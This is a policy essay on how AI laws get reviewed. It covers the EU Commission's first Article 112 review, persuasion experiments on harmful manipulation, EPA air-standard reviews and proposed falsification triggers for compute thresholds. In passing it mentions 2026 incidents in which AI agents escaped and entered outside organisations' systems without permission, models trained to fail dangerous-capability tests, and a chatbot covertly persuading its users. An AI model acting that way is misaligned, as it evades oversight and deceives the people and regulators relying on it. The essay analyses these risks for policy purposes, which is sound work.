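The Commission finished its first yearly review on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. Most of the evidence was old by then. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), officials consulted the member states in May and June 2025, took public comments until 18 July, and studied incidents reported up to 31 May, a year before the first known escapes of AI agents.

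Most member states at the meetings saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices. They pointed out that the prohibitions had applied only since February 2025 and that nobody could enforce them yet. This is a good reason to wait before judging whether the prohibitions work, but a weaker reason to delay asking what the list is missing, because people can suffer a harm the law overlooks whether or not anyone enforces the existing prohibitions.

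The public consultation drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% proposed new prohibitions, and around 20% wanted to extend the list of high-risk uses. The Commission concluded that a significant number of respondents thought the lists were sufficient, but its count included people who hadn't answered the question. Many of them may have had no opinion or responded to comment on something else.

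Officials also sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles mostly from news reports. They excluded almost half because the incidents fell outside the AI Act or because other EU laws covered them, and they also excluded cases in which nobody had yet been harmed. They looked more closely at about 30% of the incidents, or roughly 1,100.

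This method checked the two lists efficiently but did little to test the ideas behind them. An incident outside the Act's scope may be evidence that the scope is wrong, and a warning may help predict the next harm even if nobody has been hurt yet. The Commission had limited choice, because the yearly review covers only the lists. A broader review would have to start with the incidents this one discarded, except those that other laws actually deal with, such as copyright disputes.

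The review found one likely gap, which the Parliament and the Council closed seven weeks later with the two new prohibitions on AI-generated sexual material. They were already negotiating the prohibitions when the Commission published its report, so the review probably supported the decision but was not the main reason for it.

One member state and many respondents were worried about chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support. The Commission found that a few of these might already be illegal or high-risk, but that most fitted none of the high-risk uses on the list. It decided to collect more evidence. Adding a new area to the list to cover them would take a law, and the Commission's review of the areas isn't due until 2028. Officials have therefore had an early warning, but they could wait two years before they have to consider the most obvious remedy.

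The Commission published its reasons for rejecting or postponing each of the main suggestions, so critics can check in a year whether the promised evidence has arrived.

### Harmful manipulation: two opposite decisions

The EU and OpenAI reached opposite decisions in 2025 about much the same danger, harmful manipulation, and their disagreement shows what a proper review has to settle. The EU's Code made harmful manipulation one of its four fixed risks. It defines the risk as the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people with important decisions to make. The Code emphasises long conversations in which people don't realise that someone is trying to influence them.

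OpenAI had tracked persuasion as one of its main risk categories, and its recent models had reached the "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In April 2025 the company dropped the category. Under its new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would be impossible without advanced AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

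OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, but didn't specify which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would address its own part through rules on how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

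The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a "research category". The company had created these categories for dangers that didn't yet meet its criteria but deserved more study, and persuasion seems a natural candidate.

The EU and OpenAI could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about which risks to track. If a foreign government used chatbots to swing a close election, it might do lasting damage to a democracy without killing anyone. This case would fit the EU's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to society as a whole, but would probably fall outside OpenAI's. Before looking at any experiments, a reviewer therefore has to decide how much harm justifies tracking a risk.

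OpenAI has since returned to the subject because of the EU's list. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for all four of the Code's fixed risks, including harmful manipulation. According to OpenAI (2026), the document shows how its practices fit the Code and California's law, while the older framework remains the foundation of its approach.

### What two experiments add

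The strongest evidence on the capability comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

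The models also did better when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked with for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage apparently came from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited some models to human speed and length, those models did no better than debaters with extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

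By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

People had agreed to these conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion instead, giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

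Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate. That fits the evidence from outside the laboratory so far. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuasion were this powerful in practice, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. The argument has some force, but hidden influence is hard to observe, and campaigns have only recently started to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

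The small covert effect may also partly reflect how rarely people talk to a chatbot about economic policy. If so, the result is better evidence of what happens in ordinary conversations than of how well covert persuasion works when the subject comes up. This distinction matters less for a threat model, because the harm would occur through ordinary conversations. It would matter for a subject that people discuss with chatbots every day, such as their health.

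### What a reviewer should conclude

The models' ability to persuade is no longer in doubt. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments came from four companies, and some were more than a year old by the time of the follow-up. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that seven leading models persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models doing best and Grok worst. If a company set its risk tier at "more persuasive than a human expert", its current models would probably be above it already, so the tier would do very little to help officials identify which new model to worry about.

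The path to harm needs the most revision. The Code warns about influence that people don't notice, but so far open argument appears to be far more powerful. A company should therefore describe at least two scenarios. In one, a campaign uses AI to argue openly with voters who are willing to talk. In the other, someone secretly changes a chatbot that people already use for other things.

Almost any campaign with a list of phone numbers could try the open approach, but the covert one requires control over a popular chatbot. The suspects are therefore the developer, a disloyal employee, a government that pressures the company, an intruder, or perhaps the model itself. A ban on political customers would help against open campaigns, but it wouldn't stop the developer's own staff. To stop them, a company would need to record every change to the chatbot's instructions and let outsiders inspect the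 records.

A threat model should include reach as well as effect size, so a reviewer shouldn't dismiss the covert scenario because its effect is only 1 point. If effects on votes matched the effects on opinions in the experiment, a secretly altered chatbot used by 20 million voters would change about 200,000 votes. A campaign that persuaded 400,000 voters to have an open conversation, with an effect of 21 points, would change about 84,000. Effects on votes may well be smaller in both cases.

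Because the effects fade, a slow, permanent change in a population's beliefs is less likely, unless the effects of repeated conversations add up. But fading does little to prevent harm when people act soon after a conversation, as when a voter casts a ballot the next morning or a scam victim transfers money within minutes. Neither experiment tested people with important decisions to make, such as judges or ministers, so a reviewer should treat that part of the Code's definition as unexamined.

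Regulators also need to settle where persuasion legally becomes manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Regulators should not prevent a chatbot from making a good case for a policy. But if people can't tell true claims from false ones, fluently presented invented facts can look exactly like honest persuasion, and companies would have to check the claims themselves.

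The evidence supports keeping harmful manipulation on the EU's list and rewriting its scenarios around reach, control and timing. It also gives OpenAI a reasonable argument for not treating persuasion like a biological weapon. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework entirely is much harder to defend, because the most important evidence arrived only the following year, and a research category would have required the company to examine it.

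The EU will also have to connect two of its own reviews. In its yearly review, the European Commission found a significant number of incidents involving political disinformation, mostly fake videos and images, that the list of high-risk uses didn't clearly cover. It planned to clarify the coverage in guidelines. Officials who work on that list and companies that report on manipulation under the Code are studying the same danger, and each group could easily miss what the other knows.

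### Whether reviews get done

A review duty achieves nothing if people ignore it. Compliance with legal duties has been better than with the voluntary promises in McCray and colleagues' survey, but it is still poor.

The longest record comes from the EPA's five-yearly reviews of its standards for six common air pollutants. Eight reviews of each standard fell due between 1981 and 2020. The EPA's published decisions on the standards that protect health give this result:

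| Pollutant | Reviews due | Reviews completed | Standard changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Ozone | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon monoxide | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Lead | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 48 | 22 | 10 |

The EPA completed fewer than half of the reviews on the schedule Congress had set, but it changed the standard in almost half of those it completed. A review that leaves a standard unchanged isn't necessarily a failure. Carbon monoxide levels, for example, fell steeply as cars became cleaner, and the old standard may have been good enough.

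Since 2015, British ministers have generally had to include a review clause in new regulations that affect businesses, with a first report within five years. The reviewer must consider whether the regulation's aims are still appropriate, which goes well beyond checking compliance. But in 2022 a House of Lords committee complained that departments often failed to carry out these reviews. The law is also lopsided, because it requires reviewers to consider whether lighter rules would do but doesn't mention stricter ones.

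In 2018, the European Court of Auditors called the EU's system for reviewing its laws well established but incomplete. It criticised the lack of common definitions for review clauses, which can leave it unclear what kind of review legislators want. Article 112 of the AI Act partly shares this problem. It is precise about the yearly reviews of the lists, but an "evaluation and review" of the whole Act could mean a fundamental look at its theory of risk or a count of the fines authorities have imposed.

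### Keeping reviews from becoming a ritual

Critics fear that mandatory reviews become a routine in which officials collect comments, find that it is too early to judge, and promise to keep watching. The Commission's first yearly review somewhat resembles this. There is evidence for three remedies, most of it from the same American air standards.

Courts can enforce a deadline for review. The EPA set its standard for lead in 1978 and hadn't changed it by 2004, although its staff had reassessed the science by 1990. The agency finished its review only after an environmental group from Missouri sued and a court ordered it to. In 2008, after thirty years in which the science had changed a great deal, the EPA cut the permitted level to a tenth of the old one.

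The AI Act is harder to enforce in this way. A member state or another EU institution could sue the Commission for failing to act, as Sweden did over chemicals that disrupt hormones. But Article 112 only tells the Commission to assess the lists "once a year" and sets no date for submitting the findings. The Commission could argue that it did most of the first assessment in 2025 and was just slow to publish it. Legislators could remove the ambiguity by adding a calendar date.

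Outside reviewers help most when officials have to answer them. US law gives the EPA a committee of independent scientists and requires the agency to explain any important disagreement with their advice. In 2006 the committee recommended lowering the yearly limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 13 or 14, but the EPA kept it at 15. In 2009 a federal court sent the decision back because the agency hadn't adequately explained why 15 was safe. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012.

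The independence of such reviewers depends on who appoints them. In 2018 the head of the EPA dismissed a panel of particle specialists who had been advising the agency's clean air committee. The dismissed scientists met on their own and recommended a stricter limit on fine particles, but in 2020 the agency kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. Under a new president, the EPA reconsidered the limit and lowered it to 9 in 2024. Fixed terms for experts would make such interference harder, though a government could still ignore their advice.

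The EU already has suitable outside reviewers in the AI Act's Scientific Panel. The Commission could ask the panel to comment on a draft of each yearly review, then publish a reply to every recommendation it rejects. This would cost little and give the Parliament something specific to question. The panel's experts know much more about AI models than about welfare benefits or policing, so the Commission would need other specialists for much of the high-risk list.

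Published reasons work best if they also cover decisions to change nothing. Under SB 53, a developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it reviews the framework and changes nothing, it doesn't have to publish anything, so outsiders can't distinguish a careful review from a cursory one. The Code requires each update to include a list of changes and the reasons for them, but the public gets at most a summary of the full documents sent to the AI Office.

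A short public statement after every review would fix much of this. For each main risk, the company would state whether it had changed its view of the actor, the capability, the path or the harm, and name the most important evidence against its conclusion. A company that still regarded covert influence as the main danger from manipulation would have to explain why the experiment by Velez and colleagues had not changed its mind, and a company that had dropped manipulation altogether would have to explain the same about the work of Hackenburg and colleagues.

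## Falsification triggers: stating what would refute a risk theory

With a falsification trigger, legislators settle in advance which observation would refute the risk theory behind a law. This makes it harder for a reviewer to explain away contrary evidence. A reviewer who interprets evidence only after seeing it can nearly always keep the existing theory. If the theory is that larger models are more dangerous, for example, the reviewer can call dangerous small models exceptions and, when large models prove harmless, say that the danger is still coming.

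### Applying a rule and refuting it

Most triggers in AI policy activate duties when an expected danger appears, rather than test the risk theory behind the rule. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, uses the term "if-then commitments" for promises that a developer will have certain protections in place if its model reaches a certain dangerous ability. When such a trigger fires, the rule is working as planned. The AI Act's compute threshold and the risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice work in the same way.

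A falsification trigger fires when danger appears where the theory rules it out, or doesn't appear where the theory predicts it. Suppose the AI Office tests whether models can carry out a cyberattack without human help, and finds that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can. Its developer takes on extra duties, but the theory needs no revision. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP can too, an if-then commitment based on ability requires the same protections for both models, whereas under a law based on compute, the result is evidence that the law selects the wrong models.

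The AI Act lets officials correct such errors one at a time. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and a developer can contest the presumption for a harmless model above it. But the Act doesn't require anyone to tally these exceptions. If the Commission designated three small models a year, each decision could look sensible by itself, and after five years the 15 exceptions would still not officially count as evidence against the theory.

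A limit on the number of exceptions would therefore be a simple falsification trigger. Its weakness is that exceptions are found only if somebody looks for them. The Commission had announced no designation by late November 2026, but that is weak evidence of how many dangerous small models exist.

### What counts as a refutation

In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) traced the idea of falsification to Vienna in 1919. He had told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler explained the case at once without having seen the child. Popper realised that no behaviour could count against the theory, because it could explain equally well a man who drowns a child (he needs to prove he dares to commit a crime) and a man who dies trying to save one (he needs to prove he dares to attempt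 the rescue).

Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars seen close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, so photographs taken during an eclipse could have refuted it. Popper concluded that a good theory rules things out, and that a confirmation means little unless the test could have refuted the theory.

By this standard, the AI Act's concept of systemic risk is hard to test. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that legislators used it as a stand-in for their uncertainty about general-purpose models rather than as a measurable category. The definition of "high-impact capabilities" adds to the difficulty because it depends on what the most advanced models can do. Even if every model in 2030 were harmless, the most advanced would still meet the definition. The compute threshold is easier to test because it rests on a more definite claim, that models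 trained with more compute are more capable.

When even a definite prediction fails, the failure shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1954) illustrates this in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Isaac Newton thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that it would travel faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault later found that it travels more slowly. But the mistake could have been in Newton's assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles.

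A regulator would have the same problem with the small model that passed the cyberattack test. The result could mean that compute no longer tracks ability, but it could also mean that the developer under-reported its compute, that the test was too easy, or that the model learned from a much larger one whose compute should have counted. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, because the report may be false. This is a good way to catch cheating, but it also means that the observation most damaging to the theory would first reach an investigator who is looking for false reports.

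The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further than Duhem. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argued that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. In *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (1979), Joy denies that this follows from Duhem's argument. Legislators can't stop people from doing this, but they can limit it by listing the side assumptions beforehand and setting a date after which nobody may blame those assumptions for a failed prediction.

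In *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper had overlooked how stubborn good scientists are. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a follower of Newton checks whether the atmosphere has bent the light, or supposes that an unknown planet is pulling on the known one, rather than abandon the law of gravity. Scientists protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, which Lakatos called a "protective belt".

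Lakatos accepted such changes if they led to surprising predictions that came true, as when Newton's followers predicted the return of Halley's comet. He called a theory degenerating if its supporters only explained away facts they already knew. He gave Marxism as an example, because its supporters had explained each failed prediction after the event.

A protective belt of replies to objections has started to form around compute thresholds. The researcher Sara Hooker has criticised the thresholds, and Erben and colleagues answer each of her objections. If small models outperform large ones, the Commission can designate the small ones. If better data raises ability without more compute, officials can adjust the threshold. If ability comes from long computation during use, that is outside the purpose of a threshold aimed at developers. Each answer is reasonable, but together they leave few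 observations that could count against compute, though Erben and colleagues, to their credit, do describe one.

Lakatos's standard can help officials judge a proposed patch to a risk theory. Suppose someone suggests that compute would track danger again if officials also counted the compute of any larger model used to train a smaller one. That person should be able to name, before anyone runs the tests, which untested models will prove dangerous. The new count isn't worth much if it only accounts for models that the old count is already known to have misjudged.

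Lakatos also held that "there is no refutation without a better theory". This is too strict for a law, since officials can learn that a threshold selects the wrong models before they know what to use instead. But it probably describes how people behave, as legislators are unlikely to give up compute thresholds without a replacement.

### Load-bearing assumptions

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a more practical way to look for such weaknesses, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. The Army had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. In RAND's method, planners list the assumptions under an existing plan, including unwritten ones. They then look for assumptions that could plausibly fail within the period of the plan and whose failure would force them to change it significantly.

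In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, James Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success rests heavily on it. His example is a plan for dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing. It is also vulnerable on a first date, but fairly safe if the guest is your spouse and it's their birthday.

For each vulnerable assumption, the planners choose a signpost, an event or threshold showing that the assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. A forecast of rain would be a signpost for the dinner. The planners can also take shaping actions to help an assumption hold, such as reserving the table, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure, such as asking whether they could borrow a neighbour's car.

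A falsification trigger is stricter than a signpost. If the signpost is a forecast of rain, the diners may move indoors, postpone or wait. With a trigger, they would have agreed beforehand that rain at six o'clock means the patio plan has failed, even if one of them was looking forward to it.

The method seems good at finding assumptions that planners have stopped noticing. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, which surprised the head of planning. The market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. There is little evidence about whether the method leads to better plans overall. Dewar and colleagues say that nobody could prove this in the short term, and they judge the method by whether planners find it useful.

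### A trigger for the compute theory

To write a falsification trigger for the compute threshold, legislators would first have to spell out the theory behind it. One version has four claims:

1. The abilities that could cause large-scale harm appear first in the most capable general-purpose models.
2. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
3. Officials can find out how much compute a developer used.
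4. Extra duties for the developers of these models reduce the harm.

If claim 3 were false, officials could demand better records. If claim 4 were false, they could change the duties and still use compute to decide who has them. But if claim 1 or claim 2 were false, the threshold would select the wrong models, and moving it wouldn't help. The most important assumption therefore combines claims 1 and 2: models trained with more compute are more likely to have dangerous abilities.

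The next step is to derive a prediction that could fail, and it matters whether officials look at average ability or particular abilities. Across 231 language models, those with larger training runs were clearly better at predicting text. But Erben and colleagues say that compute doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do on an individual task, and danger often comes from an individual task, such as breaking into a computer network. A trigger based on average scores could fail to activate even as small models gained the specific abilities that legislators feared.

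A suitable prediction would be that, for each dangerous task, some compute threshold separates most of the models that can do it from most of those that can't. Officials could measure this by counting errors:

S = 1 − E(line) / E(none)

E(none) is the number of models that officials would misclassify if they ignored compute and gave every model the more common label, dangerous or harmless. E(line) is the number they would misclassify using the best compute threshold. S is the share of the E(none) errors that this threshold removes, so it is 1 if the threshold sorts the models perfectly and 0 if compute doesn't help.

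Suppose the AI Office tests 40 models and finds that 16 can carry out a certain cyberattack. Calling every model harmless would produce 16 errors. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP does little better, with 14 errors, but the best threshold, 3 × 10^24, produces only 4. S is then 1 − 4/16, or 75%, so the theory is fine and only the number is out of date. If the best threshold still produced 12 errors, S would be 25%, and changing the number would achieve little.

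Legislators could set the trigger at an S below 50% in two consecutive yearly tests. The 50% figure is an illustration, since the right level depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed failure. Requiring two tests keeps one odd result from setting off the trigger, but officials could then rely on a useless threshold for a second year.

The choice of models to test matters as much as the trigger level. A regulator that tests only models above 10^25 FLOP will never find dangerous ones below it, so it can't discover that compute has stopped predicting risk. The sample would have to include many smaller models, some chosen at random. The AI Office would probably have to pay outside laboratories to do much of the extra testing.

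Dewar and colleagues write that a signpost should be unambiguous and should not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. Developers have reasons to mislead. A company with a small, dangerous model may train it to fail the test, and a company that prefers the current threshold may overstate the compute behind its models. Officials should therefore compare two estimates of each model's compute before anyone sees the test results. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between a company's estimates as evidence of non-compliance.

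Two teams should also independently try to get the best performance out of each model. If somebody still suspects a fault in the tests, the judge could allow one repeat within three months and then accept the result. Officials might occasionally accept a mistaken result this way, but without a deadline a determined defender of the threshold could keep finding faults for years.

Finally, the trigger needs a deadline and a judge. The AI Office could publish the results by 30 June each year, and a group from the Scientific Panel could rule by 30 September on whether the condition had occurred. The group would decide only that question and would have to publish its reasons. The AI Office shouldn't make the ruling itself, because it enforces the threshold and, if the condition had occurred, would have to admit that it had been watching the wrong models.

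### Cheap improvements to old models

Erben and colleagues describe two developments that could undermine compute thresholds. In one, developers stop training new base models, the products of the long first stage of training, and instead improve existing ones through post-training, which uses much less compute. Models could then become far more capable while their training compute hardly changed. Erben and colleagues write that this would invalidate compute-based governance entirely, but that current evidence shows no signs of this shift.

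In the other case, algorithms improve faster than training runs grow, and officials have to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider this the more pressing problem. Breakthroughs in algorithms tend to come suddenly, and measuring efficiency by experiment on the largest models would be prohibitively expensive.

"Entirely" probably overstates the danger from low-compute post-training. Suppose one base model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and another 2 × 10^26, and the same low-compute method improves both by about the same amount. The larger model remains more capable, so ranking them by compute is still correct. But suppose one company releases five versions of the same base model, with almost identical compute, and only the fifth can carry out a cyberattack. Every compute threshold would treat the five alike. If many companies released models this way, S would fall sharply.

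Erben and colleagues find no signs of this, but their evidence is weak. They cite only a chart showing that training compute has grown quickly since 2018. The chart doesn't show that the extra compute is what makes models better. A company could train a larger base model every year and still get most of its progress from post-training.

Erben and colleagues report mixed evidence elsewhere in the same study. They estimate that one common form of post-training took Meta only about 1% as much compute as pre-training Llama 3.1 405B. Another method used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP on Tülu 405B, a model of similar size, or roughly one eighty-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. It raised the model's average score slightly, from 58.2 to 61.2.

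The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the training compute for its R1 model on post-training, and the model's reasoning improved out of proportion to that share. Erben and colleagues caution that this is a single example, and say that a year earlier they probably wouldn't have expected such a shift towards post-training. That is a good reason not to rely for long on a finding of "no signs".

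*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates the effect of several ways to save training compute. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training on specially prepared data, raised general performance by only about 2% when it used 14.4% as much compute as the original training, though the gain can be much larger on narrow tasks such as mathematics. Reusing an existing model to train a new one can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

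A company can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then match one trained with 10^26, although every answer would cost far more. The cost would discourage most customers, but perhaps not a government planning one important cyberattack. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

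The measure that Erben and colleagues used still showed no sign of trouble in 2026. Training compute was growing about fivefold a year on Epoch AI's long-run average, although the largest known run was barely bigger than the record from early 2025. Meanwhile, AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI raised the official risk levels of its models.

Outsiders would see roughly this pattern if developers were improving old base models with little extra compute, but also if they had secretly trained much larger models or found better pre-training methods. Only the first explanation is the failure that Erben and colleagues said would be fatal, while better pre-training methods would be an example of the other failure they described. The 2026 figures therefore don't show that compute has stopped tracking capability, but they are a good reason to replace "no signs" with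 "not yet tested".

The AI Office could test it by asking each leading developer which base model every release was built on, how much compute each later stage took, and how the releases scored on dangerous tasks. Legislators could then add a second, more direct condition to the trigger. This condition could be met, for example, if three base models from at least two companies each gained a specified dangerous ability through later training that used less than a tenth of the base model's compute. The comparison should include only versions that have already learned to follow instructions, since a raw base model may fail a test simply because it doesn't respond to requests properly.

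DeepSeek-R1's post-training took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, so a similar model would exceed the limit of a tenth and wouldn't count, even if it had gained a dangerous ability. Regulators would also need records to apply the trigger. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers needn't report details of training steps that together take less than 20% of a model's total compute, unless the authorities ask. This would reduce paperwork, but it would also leave out details of the steps the trigger covers, so the AI Office would have to ask for them every time.

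### A trigger for the theory that risk begins on the market

The AI Act's exemption for research and testing rests on a different theory. Outsiders can suffer serious harm only if a model reaches them, and a model reaches them only when its developer releases it. Duties that begin at release would therefore come early enough.

The load-bearing claim is that unreleased models don't reach outsiders. Taken literally, it resembles Lakatos's example "all swans are white", which a single black swan would refute. Few legislators would take it so literally, since an employee could always misuse an unreleased model. A fairer version is that such harm is too rare and too small to justify duties before release. A trigger for this version might look as follows:

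| Part | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Unreleased models will not enter the computer systems of outside organisations without permission |
| Measure | Number of confirmed cases involving a model that was not yet on any market |
| Level | Two cases within 12 months, or one that causes serious damage |
| Data source | Developers' incident reports, complaints from affected organisations, and computer logs that the AI Office can demand |
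| Deadline | A ruling within 60 days of each reported case |
| Judge | Five members of the Scientific Panel with no ties to the developer |

The data can't come only from developers' reports, because a company could then prevent the theory from being refuted by not reporting, as OpenAI's missing report in 2026 shows.

If legislators had adopted this wording in 2024, the 2026 incidents would have been its first serious test. OpenAI's July incident would probably have counted, because it involved an internal research model. The other cases would have needed closer examination, because if the agent in one of them ran on a model that customers could already buy, the incident would be evidence that testing can be dangerous, but not that unreleased models are. A trigger requiring one case would therefore probably have fired, while one requiring two might not have.

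The theory assumes that companies can contain their unreleased models, so defenders of the exemption couldn't save it by blaming a badly built test environment. They could argue more convincingly that the agents did little damage. Legislators would therefore have to decide, when they write the trigger, whether unauthorised access counts even if the agent breaks nothing. It probably should, because an agent that gets into a hospital's computers and changes nothing has still shown that it could get in.

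Anyone who writes this trigger now already knows about the 2026 incidents, so counting them wouldn't test a risky prediction in Popper's sense. A fair trigger would count only later incidents. Legislators can change the exemption in response to the 2026 incidents without a trigger.

The trigger would also miss harm that stays hidden. For instance, a company might use an unreleased model to gain an unfair advantage over its competitors without any agent breaking into anything. To catch such cases, officials would need separate predictions about how companies use their models internally.

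### No such clause in the main AI laws

The AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 contain no clause stating what would refute the risk theories behind them. Kolt and colleagues found that prominent AI frameworks don't even specify what information would lead to a change, which is a weaker requirement. A less prominent law or bill may contain a refutation clause.

The provisions closest to a falsification trigger leave out its most important part, a statement of what evidence would refute the risk theory. Article 51(3) of the AI Act does not specify what measure or level would make a new compute threshold "necessary", and it rests on the assumption that some threshold will work. Under the Code, the company decides what counts as a reason to reassess its safety framework early. California's Department of Technology can recommend a measure other than compute, but it does not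 have to say in advance what evidence would persuade it.

Legislators have understandable reasons for leaving out falsification triggers, since few people negotiating a bill would gain much from them. The bill's supporters may fear that opponents will quote a trigger as an admission that the law could be wrong, and that companies will hire experts to argue every year that its condition has been met. Opponents may prefer to repeal the law whenever they have the votes.

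### Quiet years and successful prevention

The most serious objection to falsification triggers is that a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against a theory that predicts rare ones. Suppose legislators believe that, without regulation, AI has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. If they're right, the chance of five unregulated years without one is 0.98^5, or about 90%, compared with 100% if there is no danger. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should still give the legislators' view a probability of about 47% after those five years. If the legislators are right, it would take about 148 years for the chance of having had no catastrophe to fall below 5%.

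If the law works, years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence about the risk. Suppose the law cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 0.2%. Five years without one are then 99% likely, so officials would see almost the same record whether the law had greatly reduced the risk or there had been no risk to reduce. A clause that repealed the law if no catastrophe had happened by 2030 would be almost as likely to remove a very useful law as a useless one.

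A single catastrophe would also be a poor trigger, even for someone who thinks the law is too weak. It would come too late to protect the people it killed, and it might not show which assumption had failed, since a disaster can happen even when the theory is right and the law has greatly reduced the danger.

The objection is correct about these triggers, but supporters of a law still need to say what would count against their theory. If they treat every incident as proof that AI is dangerous and every quiet year as proof that the law is working, no evidence could ever refute it. Adler's theory had the same problem, since it could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who tries to save one.

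Officials can test the steps leading to a catastrophe without waiting for the catastrophe. A town behind a flood wall may stay dry for 50 years, but engineers can still measure how high the river rises. If the water regularly comes halfway up the wall, the town has good reason to keep the wall. If the river never leaves its bed, even in the wettest winters, the engineers should re-examine their idea of where floods come from.

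Officials can treat the threat of an AI-assisted biological attack in a similar way. Suppose the theory is that a model can help a novice with difficult laboratory work. Researchers could test this without a pathogen or an attack by asking two groups of novices to grow a harmless organism that requires the same skills. One group would have a model and the other only a search engine. If the group with the model did no better, that would refute the claim for that model.

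This reply works well for theories about how harm happens, but it has gaps. Even if novices get no useful help from a model, trained biologists might, or the model might do the work itself by controlling laboratory equipment. Researchers can rule out only one path to catastrophe at a time, and one they missed could be enough to cause it. Duhem's problem also returns, because the harmless organism used as a substitute may be easier or harder to grow than a dangerous one, so defenders of the theory can blame the substitute for a result that contradicts them.

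Test results also go out of date. When a model fails to help novices, defenders of the risk theory can answer that next year's model will succeed. That is a fair answer once, since models do improve, but not if they repeat it every year. They could be asked to give a date and a level at the start, such as a model that doubles novices' success rate by the end of 2028. If no such model appeared by then, they would have to give up the claim or explain why a new prediction deserved more trust than the old one.

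Researchers can't properly test some steps in a risk theory. They can't give people the means to kill thousands and count how many use them, and they can't test whether humans would lose control of a model far more capable than any that exists. They can study weaker models in simulated settings, but someone who expects the danger to appear only at much higher ability will reasonably say that the results prove little.

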